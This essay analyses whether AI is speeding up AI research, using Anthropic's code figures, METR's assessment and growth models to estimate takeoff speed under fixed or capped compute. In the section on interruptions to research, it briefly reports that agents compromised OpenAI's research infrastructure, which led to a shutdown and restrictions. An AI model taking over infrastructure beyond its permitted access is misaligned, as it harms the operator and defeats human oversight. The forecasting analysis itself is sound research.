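Writing 45 times as much code doesn't produce 45 times as much research. Researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments and interpret the results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research from an earlier Anthropic figure, which put code per contributor in the second quarter of 2026 at 8 times its 2021–2024 level. He described a researcher's output as

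Y = q^b · o^(1−b)

where q is the amount of code, o is the amount of everything else, and b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises M-fold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of M^b. With half of all time spent on coding, 8 times the code gives 2.8 times the output.

This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, but Kwa found that the output gain hardly depends on this assumption. If other work is a bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so they can produce 8 times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding far more productive. This frees a lot of time for the other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers code nearly all day, and the gain per hour must be smaller. The two effects almost cancel, so elasticities from 0.5 to 2 give an output gain between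 2.75-fold and 2.91-fold.

The effects of elasticity cancel out only when code has risen about 7-fold. For the newer figure, a 45-fold rise, Kwa's equations give an output gain of 3.7-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7-fold at 1 and 12-fold at 2, so the larger rise gives a less precise estimate.

Lines of code may also be a bad measure of useful code. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this with a factor of 1.83 and assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which gives an output gain of only 1.8-fold to 2.1-fold. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5-fold, and he notes that some colleagues disagree with his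 assumptions.

Employees' own estimates vary even more. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median respondent said AI had raised output 4-fold. Respondents to a broader survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI made them about 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In the early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

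Research effort also includes experiment compute. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt combined the two inputs as

I = L^0.55 · C^0.45

where L is research labour and C is experiment compute. He was sceptical of the 4-fold survey result and put the gain in labour at about 1.55-fold in April 2026. The table applies Kwa's square-root rule and then Greenblatt's formula to Anthropic's code figures, on the assumption that experiment compute stayed on its old trend.

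| Quarter | Code per person | Implied labour | Implied research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Early 2026 | 5.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Spring 2026 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Summer 2026 | 45-fold | 6.7-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last row may not be comparable with the others. The earlier figures cover everyone who had contributed code in the past twelve months, while the filing refers to engineers. The jump from 8-fold to 45-fold in one quarter could partly reflect a change in how Anthropic counts.

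### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on results comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

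The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its March 2024 to October 2025 rate, but would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

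Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see no change except a single jump at Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. Adding recent internal models made that interpretation harder to defend and raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a ratio of 1.97. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.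 Both ratios rely on Anthropic's internal data, so they are not fully independent.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the first increase in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

Outsiders can't check these judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most useful figures for comparing the two laws. The public measure, AECI, combines the effects of better algorithms and greater training compute.

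### Other explanations for the steeper trend

Anthropic's recent speed-up may be due to reasoning training rather than AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up on Epoch's index, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't change pace until late 2025, when they began to rise about twice as fast. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI might be expected to have sped up a second time, since its researchers also rely heavily on agents.

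Two other results fit this explanation. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other developers' models. Epoch AI found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted three capability measures best, though several other curves fitted each measure nearly as well. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

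But the dates fit this explanation poorly. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's scores began to rise faster. For the explanation to hold, the new training must have become important only when Anthropic expanded it. Cotra and Denain also found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so OpenAI may have had a second acceleration of a different kind.

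AI assistance also fits the timing poorly. Scores began to rise faster in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of research and development work in February 2026. The rough calculation in the table puts research effort in late 2025 at only 1.3 times its old trend. AI assistance is therefore a much better explanation for why fast progress continued in 2026 than for why it began.

If effort was still rising quickly in 2026, the trend should also have kept getting steeper. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores since the change as roughly a straight line, although the data are sparse and noisy. A straight line could mean that progress responds weakly to effort, that problems were getting harder, or that recent research gains had not yet reached finished models.

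In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. A jump could come from a larger model. In spring 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one possible cause of the Mythos result was an unusually large increase in training compute. METR later saw Anthropic's compute figures and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the overall acceleration.

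Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. He calculates that if Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to below 50%. Anthropic could probably afford the extra compute, since Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about 8-fold in early 2026. That revenue could also have paid for more staff.

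The choice of tasks could also exaggerate the speed-up. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and these are the easiest tasks to put in a test, so scores may have risen faster than the models' usefulness in ordinary work. The tests behind AECI are also increasingly saturated (models already get most of the questions right), which makes recent differences harder to measure.

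A separate measure, METR's time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had possibly grown faster from 2024. That faster growth would have started well before agents did much research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities useful for AI research were improving quickly but had become harder to measure. The time horizon is therefore some evidence that progress has sped up, but it doesn't show that AI assistance caused the speedup.

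### How strongly progress responded

Suppose the pace of progress did double because of greater research effort. In the Jones formula, raising effort by a factor of E initially multiplies the pace by E^λ, so

λ = ln 2 / ln E

If effort doubled, λ is 1. If it rose 4-fold, λ is 0.5, and if it rose 10-fold, λ is about 0.3.

This leaves out the growing difficulty of the problems. In the earlier illustration, efficiency triples every year while cumulative research doubles. After a year at twice that pace, efficiency is three times as high as on the old trend, and further gains are as hard to get as if effort had been cut in half. To keep the pace doubled, a company then needs

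λ = ln 2 / ln(E/2)

| Research effort relative to its old trend | λ at the start | λ after a year at double pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | No value fits |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 0.3 | 0.43 |

The correction depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is 1.58 in this illustration. If r were 1, a 10-fold rise in effort would imply a λ of 0.58 after a year instead of 0.43.

METR's ratio also describes total capability, which depends on training compute as well as algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if training compute kept growing at its old rate, the whole speedup had to come from algorithmic progress. If compute and algorithms had each contributed half of earlier progress, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its old pace to double the pace of total progress. If algorithms had contributed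 two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Using 2.5 instead of 2 raises the initial λ for a 4-fold rise in effort from 0.5 to 0.66.

Cotra then estimated how much research labour this pace would require. She assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. A pace two to three times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour. She raised this to about 10 times because ideas had become harder to find during the year. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic employees have reported informally.

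Her 10-fold figure can't be used to estimate λ, because it already assumes that λ is 1. The employees' 12-fold figure doesn't assume a value for λ, but it is only an informal impression. With compute on its old trend, 12 times the labour gives 3.9 times the research effort under Greenblatt's formula, which implies a λ of about 0.5 at the start and about 1 after a year. If experiment compute had also risen 12-fold relative to its old trend, research effort would be up 12-fold, and λ would be only 0.28 at the start and 0.39 after a year.

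The code figures give much higher values of λ. They imply that effort in summer 2026 was 2.8 times its old trend, so explaining a year of progress at double pace would require a λ of about 2. That is implausibly high, so probably either the code figures understate the rise in effort, the pace didn't fully double, or something besides effort contributed.

METR's estimates, if correct, are evidence against a time law with a constant growth rate. If the growth of training compute did not change, the law predicts a ratio of 1, but even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is 1.1. A defender of the law could reply that reasoning training caused a one-time change in the growth rate, or that Anthropic had a lucky year. METR's confidence interval reflects uncertainty about the slope of the line, but long-run trends also vary by chance. Farmer and Lafond's results imply a one-year standard error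 of 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold, so tripling twice in a year instead of once would be only one to two standard errors above the trend.

The cumulative-effort law can explain a sustained doubling if effort reached about four times its old trend by the end of the year. The employees' 12-fold figure implies that increase if compute stayed on its trend. If effort rose much more than that, λ is probably well below 1. The evidence from 2026 therefore favours the view that progress responds to effort, but it fits values of λ from about 0.3 to 1.

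### What companies would need to publish

The most important missing number is how much compute AI companies use for experiments. Anthropic has proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The compute figures would help test Tadepalli's argument if they separated experiments from final training runs and from serving customers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

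A survey of how researchers spend their time could also show how far other work limits the benefit of faster coding. In Kwa's model, if the amount of code has risen 8-fold, researchers spend 17% of their time coding at an elasticity of 0.5, 50% at an elasticity of 1 and 83% at an elasticity of 2. The shares of research spending that go to staff, AI agents and experiments would roughly indicate how much weight to give each in a measure of total effort.

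Davidson asked companies to publish comparisons at equal training compute. As a measure of output, these would separate algorithmic progress from scale, which AECI can't do. Each result would need both the date researchers made the improvement and the model's release date, because a delay of several months between them could link the gains to the wrong level of effort.

Interruptions to research could provide more direct evidence. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it imposed further restrictions on its Astra model. Compute for models of that class fell 59% in the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop, so total compute in the affected reinforcement learning work hardly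 changed. OpenAI did not report what happened to the rate of algorithmic progress.

A longer interruption to either agents or experiment compute, with the other held steady, would show how much each matters. Randomly withholding AI from some researchers would be better, but METR found that developers' reluctance to work without AI prevented such an experiment.

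## What each law implies for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows once AI does most AI research. Under the time law, automating research does not speed up progress, because progress depends only on elapsed time. Under the cumulative-effort law, a sudden expansion of the research workforce speeds up progress at once. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

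### The initial jump

In the Jones formula, multiplying research effort by ten multiplies the pace of progress at that moment by 10^λ. This factor is 1 under the time law, 10 under the cumulative-effort law, and about 2.5 at the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish.

Automation could begin with a much larger jump in labour. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times the labour but no extra chips for experiments. Labour makes up half of research effort in their calculation. They applied a λ of 0.6 only to the number of researchers, because people working side by side duplicate some of one another's work, and faster thinking doesn't add to that duplication.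 The extra researchers therefore multiply the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the faster thinking by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of about 15.

Five AI researchers who considered the same scenario estimated, on average, that overall AI progress would speed up 5-fold. Their average rose to 14-fold when they estimated the separate causes, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. If software accounts for half of all progress, these estimates imply speed-ups of 10-fold and 28-fold for software alone. Forethought settled on a range of 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

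As the earlier illustration showed, a single jump doesn't keep progress above its old trend for long. Lasting acceleration needs effort to keep growing.

### When better AI means more researchers

If AI does all the research, a company's research labour depends on what its chips can run. Suppose efficiency doubles, so that each AI researcher needs half as much computing power. The same chips can then run twice as many. In their basic model, Chan and colleagues therefore make research effort proportional to efficiency, I = kA. Putting this into the Jones formula gives

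(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

Under the time law, both exponents are zero, so growth stays at θ. Under the cumulative-effort law, λ is 1, and progress accelerates only if β is below 1. This is equivalent to Wright's exponent w being above 1, which means that doubling all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency. The cumulative-effort law therefore allows either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on w.

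Eth and Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, r is 0.63, the next two doublings last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, r is 1.7 and the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Those times add up to 8 months, by which point efficiency would be infinite.

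Nobody expects infinite efficiency. Physical limits would eventually push r below 1, but they could be a long way off.

The inference from efficiency to labour is weaker when A measures training efficiency, as it does in most of the data, because more efficient training produces a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, but call this assumption "potentially questionable".

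### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues then calculated how quickly progress could accelerate. They used the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 that they had averaged from Ho and Whitfill's estimates. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency raises the pace 1.31-fold and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly the current rate. A tenfold pace takes 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to 9:

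4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the same model, efficiency becomes infinite two months later, so the formula would have to fail by about then.

The calculation is conservative in that it starts at today's pace and leaves out any initial jump, but its λ of 1.40 is unrealistically high. The table shows the results for other values of λ, all starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

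| Assumptions | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | Tenfold pace after 17 months |
| Same r, λ of 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | Tenfold pace after 23 months |
| Same r, λ from Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 93% | Tenfold pace after 56 months |
| Lower r | 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 89% | Tenfold pace after 37 months |
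| Both exponents from Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 106% | Pace halves after 70 months |
| Chan and colleagues, labour a third of effort | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 146% | Pace falls by 63% in 17 months |

The first three rows have the same r, but the time until progress is ten times as fast ranges from 17 months to almost five years. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ strongly affects how soon anyone would notice. Most discussion of takeoff focuses on r, which is also the easier of the two to estimate.

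The last row applies if labour contributes only a third of research effort and the supply of chips is fixed. The number of AI researchers grows as before, but each doubling raises effort by only 26%. After 17 months, efficiency is 6 times its starting value, compared with 14 times if today's pace had continued and about 360 times in the original calculation.

Given that adjustment, the 17-month figure probably relies on a value of r that is too high. Chan and colleagues define r as the return to labour alone, because their scenario holds computing power roughly constant, but the estimates they use come from years when computing power was growing fast.

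### Conditions for an explosion when chips are fixed

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between experiment compute and labour. Whitfill and Wu worked out when efficiency would grow explosively after AI had replaced human researchers, with all computing power held constant. In the notation used here, with γ as the weight of compute in research effort, their conditions are:

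| Compute and labour | σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Above 1 | λ > β |
| Intermediate case | 1 | (1 − γ)·λ > β |
| Complements | Below 1 | β < 0 |

If the inputs are substitutes, AI labour can eventually do nearly all the work, and the usual condition applies, that r must be above 1. In the intermediate case, r multiplied by labour's share of effort must be above 1. If that share is one third, r must be above 3, which is higher than the central estimate for any area of AI that Ho and Whitfill studied.

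If compute and research labor are complements, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. Endless acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because even a constant human workforce would then be enough to cause an explosion.

Their own estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show which condition applies. But progress could still speed up a lot even if the condition isn't met. With equal weights and a σ of 0.83, effort can rise to at most 32 times its starting level. If λ is 1, progress could at first run up to 32 times as fast, and would slow down only as ideas became harder to find.

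AI researchers might also raise the ceiling. In Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments, the number of useful experiments is

x × research compute/training compute

where x measures how well small experiments stand in for large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, x is 1,000. A constant x makes no difference to the conditions, but if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, x would rise and the supply of useful experiments would grow without any new chips. There is some precedent for this. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, as Forethought points out.

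### What the published forecasts assume

The main forecasts use similar equations but start them at different points.

| Forecast | Starting point | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, March 2025 | Efficiency doubles monthly after automation | 0.5 to 2 | An explosion is "at least decently likely" |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Software progress jumps 2-fold to 32-fold | 0.4 to 3.6 | About a 60% chance of at least 3 years of AI progress in one year, and 20% for at least 10 years |
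| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Today's pace, no jump | 1.39 | Tenfold pace after 17 months |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026 | Partial automation, as now | 1 | Feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration |

Even in the March report's slow case, AI software improves quickly. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this 30-fold gain to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from more and better chips. With an r of 3 and the same first doubling, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than 5.

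The August forecast depends on a series of judgements about r. Forethought started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It doubled this to 2.8 because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, and raised it to 4 to include post-training. It then lowered r to 3 because the supply of compute for experiments is fixed, to 1.7 because there would be no new hardware scales at which to look for easy improvements, and to 1.2 because returns get worse as software approaches its limits. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps end at about 0.6, and progress slows down after the initial jump.

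At the median values, feedback adds little speed. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which are about 11 orders of magnitude away at the middle of its range. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, when efficiency has improved roughly 70-fold. By then, feedback has raised the pace by less than 50% beyond the initial eightfold jump. Most of the speed in a typical simulation therefore comes from progress responding to a sudden increase in effort, which would not happen under the time law.

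*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether acceleration could already sustain itself. The relevant quantity is the product of three numbers: the return to research, the percentage by which research effort rises for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a given proportion. The paper puts the return at 1 and the last number at 6.5, so the condition is

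1 × (rise in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave researchers almost no benefit. If AI has since quadrupled research output, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the gain is about 9% per point.

The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. The 15% threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year. With Epoch AI's guess of a 10-fold yearly gain, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, so feedback would already be strong enough. But the 9% figure relies on the 4-fold survey result, which is probably too high. A 2-fold gain would give only about 4% per point, below either threshold. These per-point figures also average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers,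 so the latest models may add more per point.

All four forecasts hold the supply of chips fixed, at least in their main calculations, although it has been growing quickly. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose that continues, r for all inputs together is 1, and labour makes up a third of effort. Without AI researchers, efficiency would also grow 3.3-fold a year. With them, labour grows with both the number of chips and their efficiency. If n is the growth rate of compute, the steady rate becomes

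g = r·n/(1 − r/3)

which is about 6-fold a year. Automation would make progress permanently faster without making it explode.

More capable AI could also earn more money, which would pay for more chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) modelled these wider loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies their framework, several loops can together produce self-sustaining acceleration even when none could alone. Chan and colleagues add that, in this model, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Loops that require building factories and data centres would take longer than those that depend only on software.

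Forecasters outside this literature have been more cautious. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. Both forecasts predate most of the recent evidence that AI is speeding up research.

### Time between rounds of improvement

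A fixed delay between rounds of improvement keeps efficiency finite, as the earlier six-month example showed. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that efficiency can become infinite by some date only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit. Growth can then be extremely fast, but efficiency is finite on every date.

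The time needed for training runs is an obstacle to very short rounds. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a 10-fold gain for building a better model. Forethought tested a version of its August model with retraining that speeds up in this way, and its main conclusion stayed the same.

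Ord considers it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. He thinks progress could plausibly start at human speed, accelerate while the generation time falls, and then settle into a much faster exponential. It would eventually level off as AI reached the limits of its algorithms, hardware or data.

Even with a minimum generation time, the faster exponential could be extreme. The laboratory in the earlier example makes its models 1.7 times as efficient twice a year. If AI shortened each round to a month without reducing the gain, efficiency would rise about 580-fold a year. Progress would again depend on elapsed time, as under the time law, but a forecast based on the old rate would be far too low. The time law could therefore describe AI progress well both before and after automation, but poorly during the transition from the old rate to the new one.

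### The case for a slow takeoff

The optimistic values of r all come from periods when people did the research. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested the underlying models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews a longer-running philosophical dispute, in which sceptics such as Thorstad argue that singularity predictions depend on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth.

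Sceptics of a fast takeoff could be right even if progress doesn't depend on time alone. If both exponents take their Stockfish values and labour makes up a third of effort, a thousandfold increase in research labour initially speeds up progress only 2.5-fold. Efficiency rises 13-fold over about ten months, by which time harder problems have slowed progress to its original pace. This is close to the view of Erdil and Barnett, who, according to Forethought, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

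Exponents this low are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recent record. If AI assistance has already doubled the pace of progress there, and experiment compute stayed on its old trend, they imply that research labour rose about 200-fold. Even the informal estimates by Anthropic's staff put the rise at only 12-fold. The low exponents could still be right if much of the acceleration came from reasoning training or extra compute.

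Another argument is that AI will improve some parts of the work much faster than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a system that needs two processes, with compute costs that add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two processes each account for half the cost and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that one falls to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Progress could therefore come in spurts that end when AI has used up the easy gains. This seems a good reason to doubt smooth acceleration over many orders of magnitude, but it is less clear which parts of the research AI would be unable to improve, since AI systems already contribute to most of them.

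The models also assume that enough ordinary researchers can match a few excellent ones, which may be false. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. If that is false, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher will soon achieve little. But this could also make takeoff faster, because improving the quality of AI researchers would then help more than the models assume.

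Finally, training efficiency could accelerate without much effect outside AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a near-term acceleration more likely in narrow abilities, on tasks where a computer can check the answer, than in broad abilities. In that case, a forecast of A alone would overstate how much AI improves in fields where feedback is slow or expensive, such as biology.

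These arguments are strongest against unlimited acceleration, which requires r to stay above 1 over a huge range. A large temporary speed-up requires only that λ and labour's share of effort are not too small, so the arguments are weaker against it.

### If research or computing power slows down

The same equations apply if research effort grows more slowly or governments cap it. Progress then continues unchanged under the time law but slows under the cumulative-effort law, though not immediately, because cumulative effort is still growing.

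In the earlier illustration, cumulative effort doubles and efficiency triples every year. Under the effort law, if yearly effort starts growing at half its old rate, efficiency rises 2.6-fold instead of 3-fold in the first year, a difference too small to measure. Over five years, it rises 40-fold instead of 243-fold. If a harsher policy halved research effort overnight and held it there, efficiency would rise 1.6-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold over five years.

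Most people who work on takeoff assume this slowdown would happen. Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably "slow dramatically" with a tenth as many researchers, and use this to support the idea that many more researchers would speed it up. The argument is persuasive against a literal time law, but it may be weaker support for a speedup, because adding ten times as many researchers could produce a lot of duplicated work, whereas losing 90% of them could leave essential work undone.

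A shortage of experiment compute might slow research only modestly. According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast thought they would make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. That implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22, much lower than the two-thirds share that Ho and Whitfill used. If the interviewees are right, automated researchers would have less trouble working with a fixed supply of chips.

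Compute growth may slow even without any policy. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites work by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) on whether the size of the economy could prevent that from continuing. Local opposition is another constraint, and at least 20 data centre projects were cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

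Freezing the supply of chips would have a better chance of slowing progress before AI can do all AI research, because better software doesn't increase the number of human researchers. If governments imposed the freeze just as AI became able to do all the research, software could still improve about 30-fold in the following year, even in Eth and Davidson's slow case.

A cap on the size of training runs could slow measured progress even under the time law, because many past inventions saved more compute in larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with the formula

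C = min(A, T)·T

where C is capability and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With T capped at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further has no effect. Automated researchers could push A to 10,000 without producing a better model.

Those unused algorithms would start to matter if the cap were lifted. Raising T from 100 to 1,000 would increase capability from 10,000 to 1,000,000, a 100-fold gain from 10 times the compute. A long cap on training runs could therefore end in a sudden jump in capability if research continued while it was in place.

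Real algorithms are unlikely to be this dependent on scale. Researchers may have found so many methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a lasting cap, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, so progress could be faster than past results at that size suggest.
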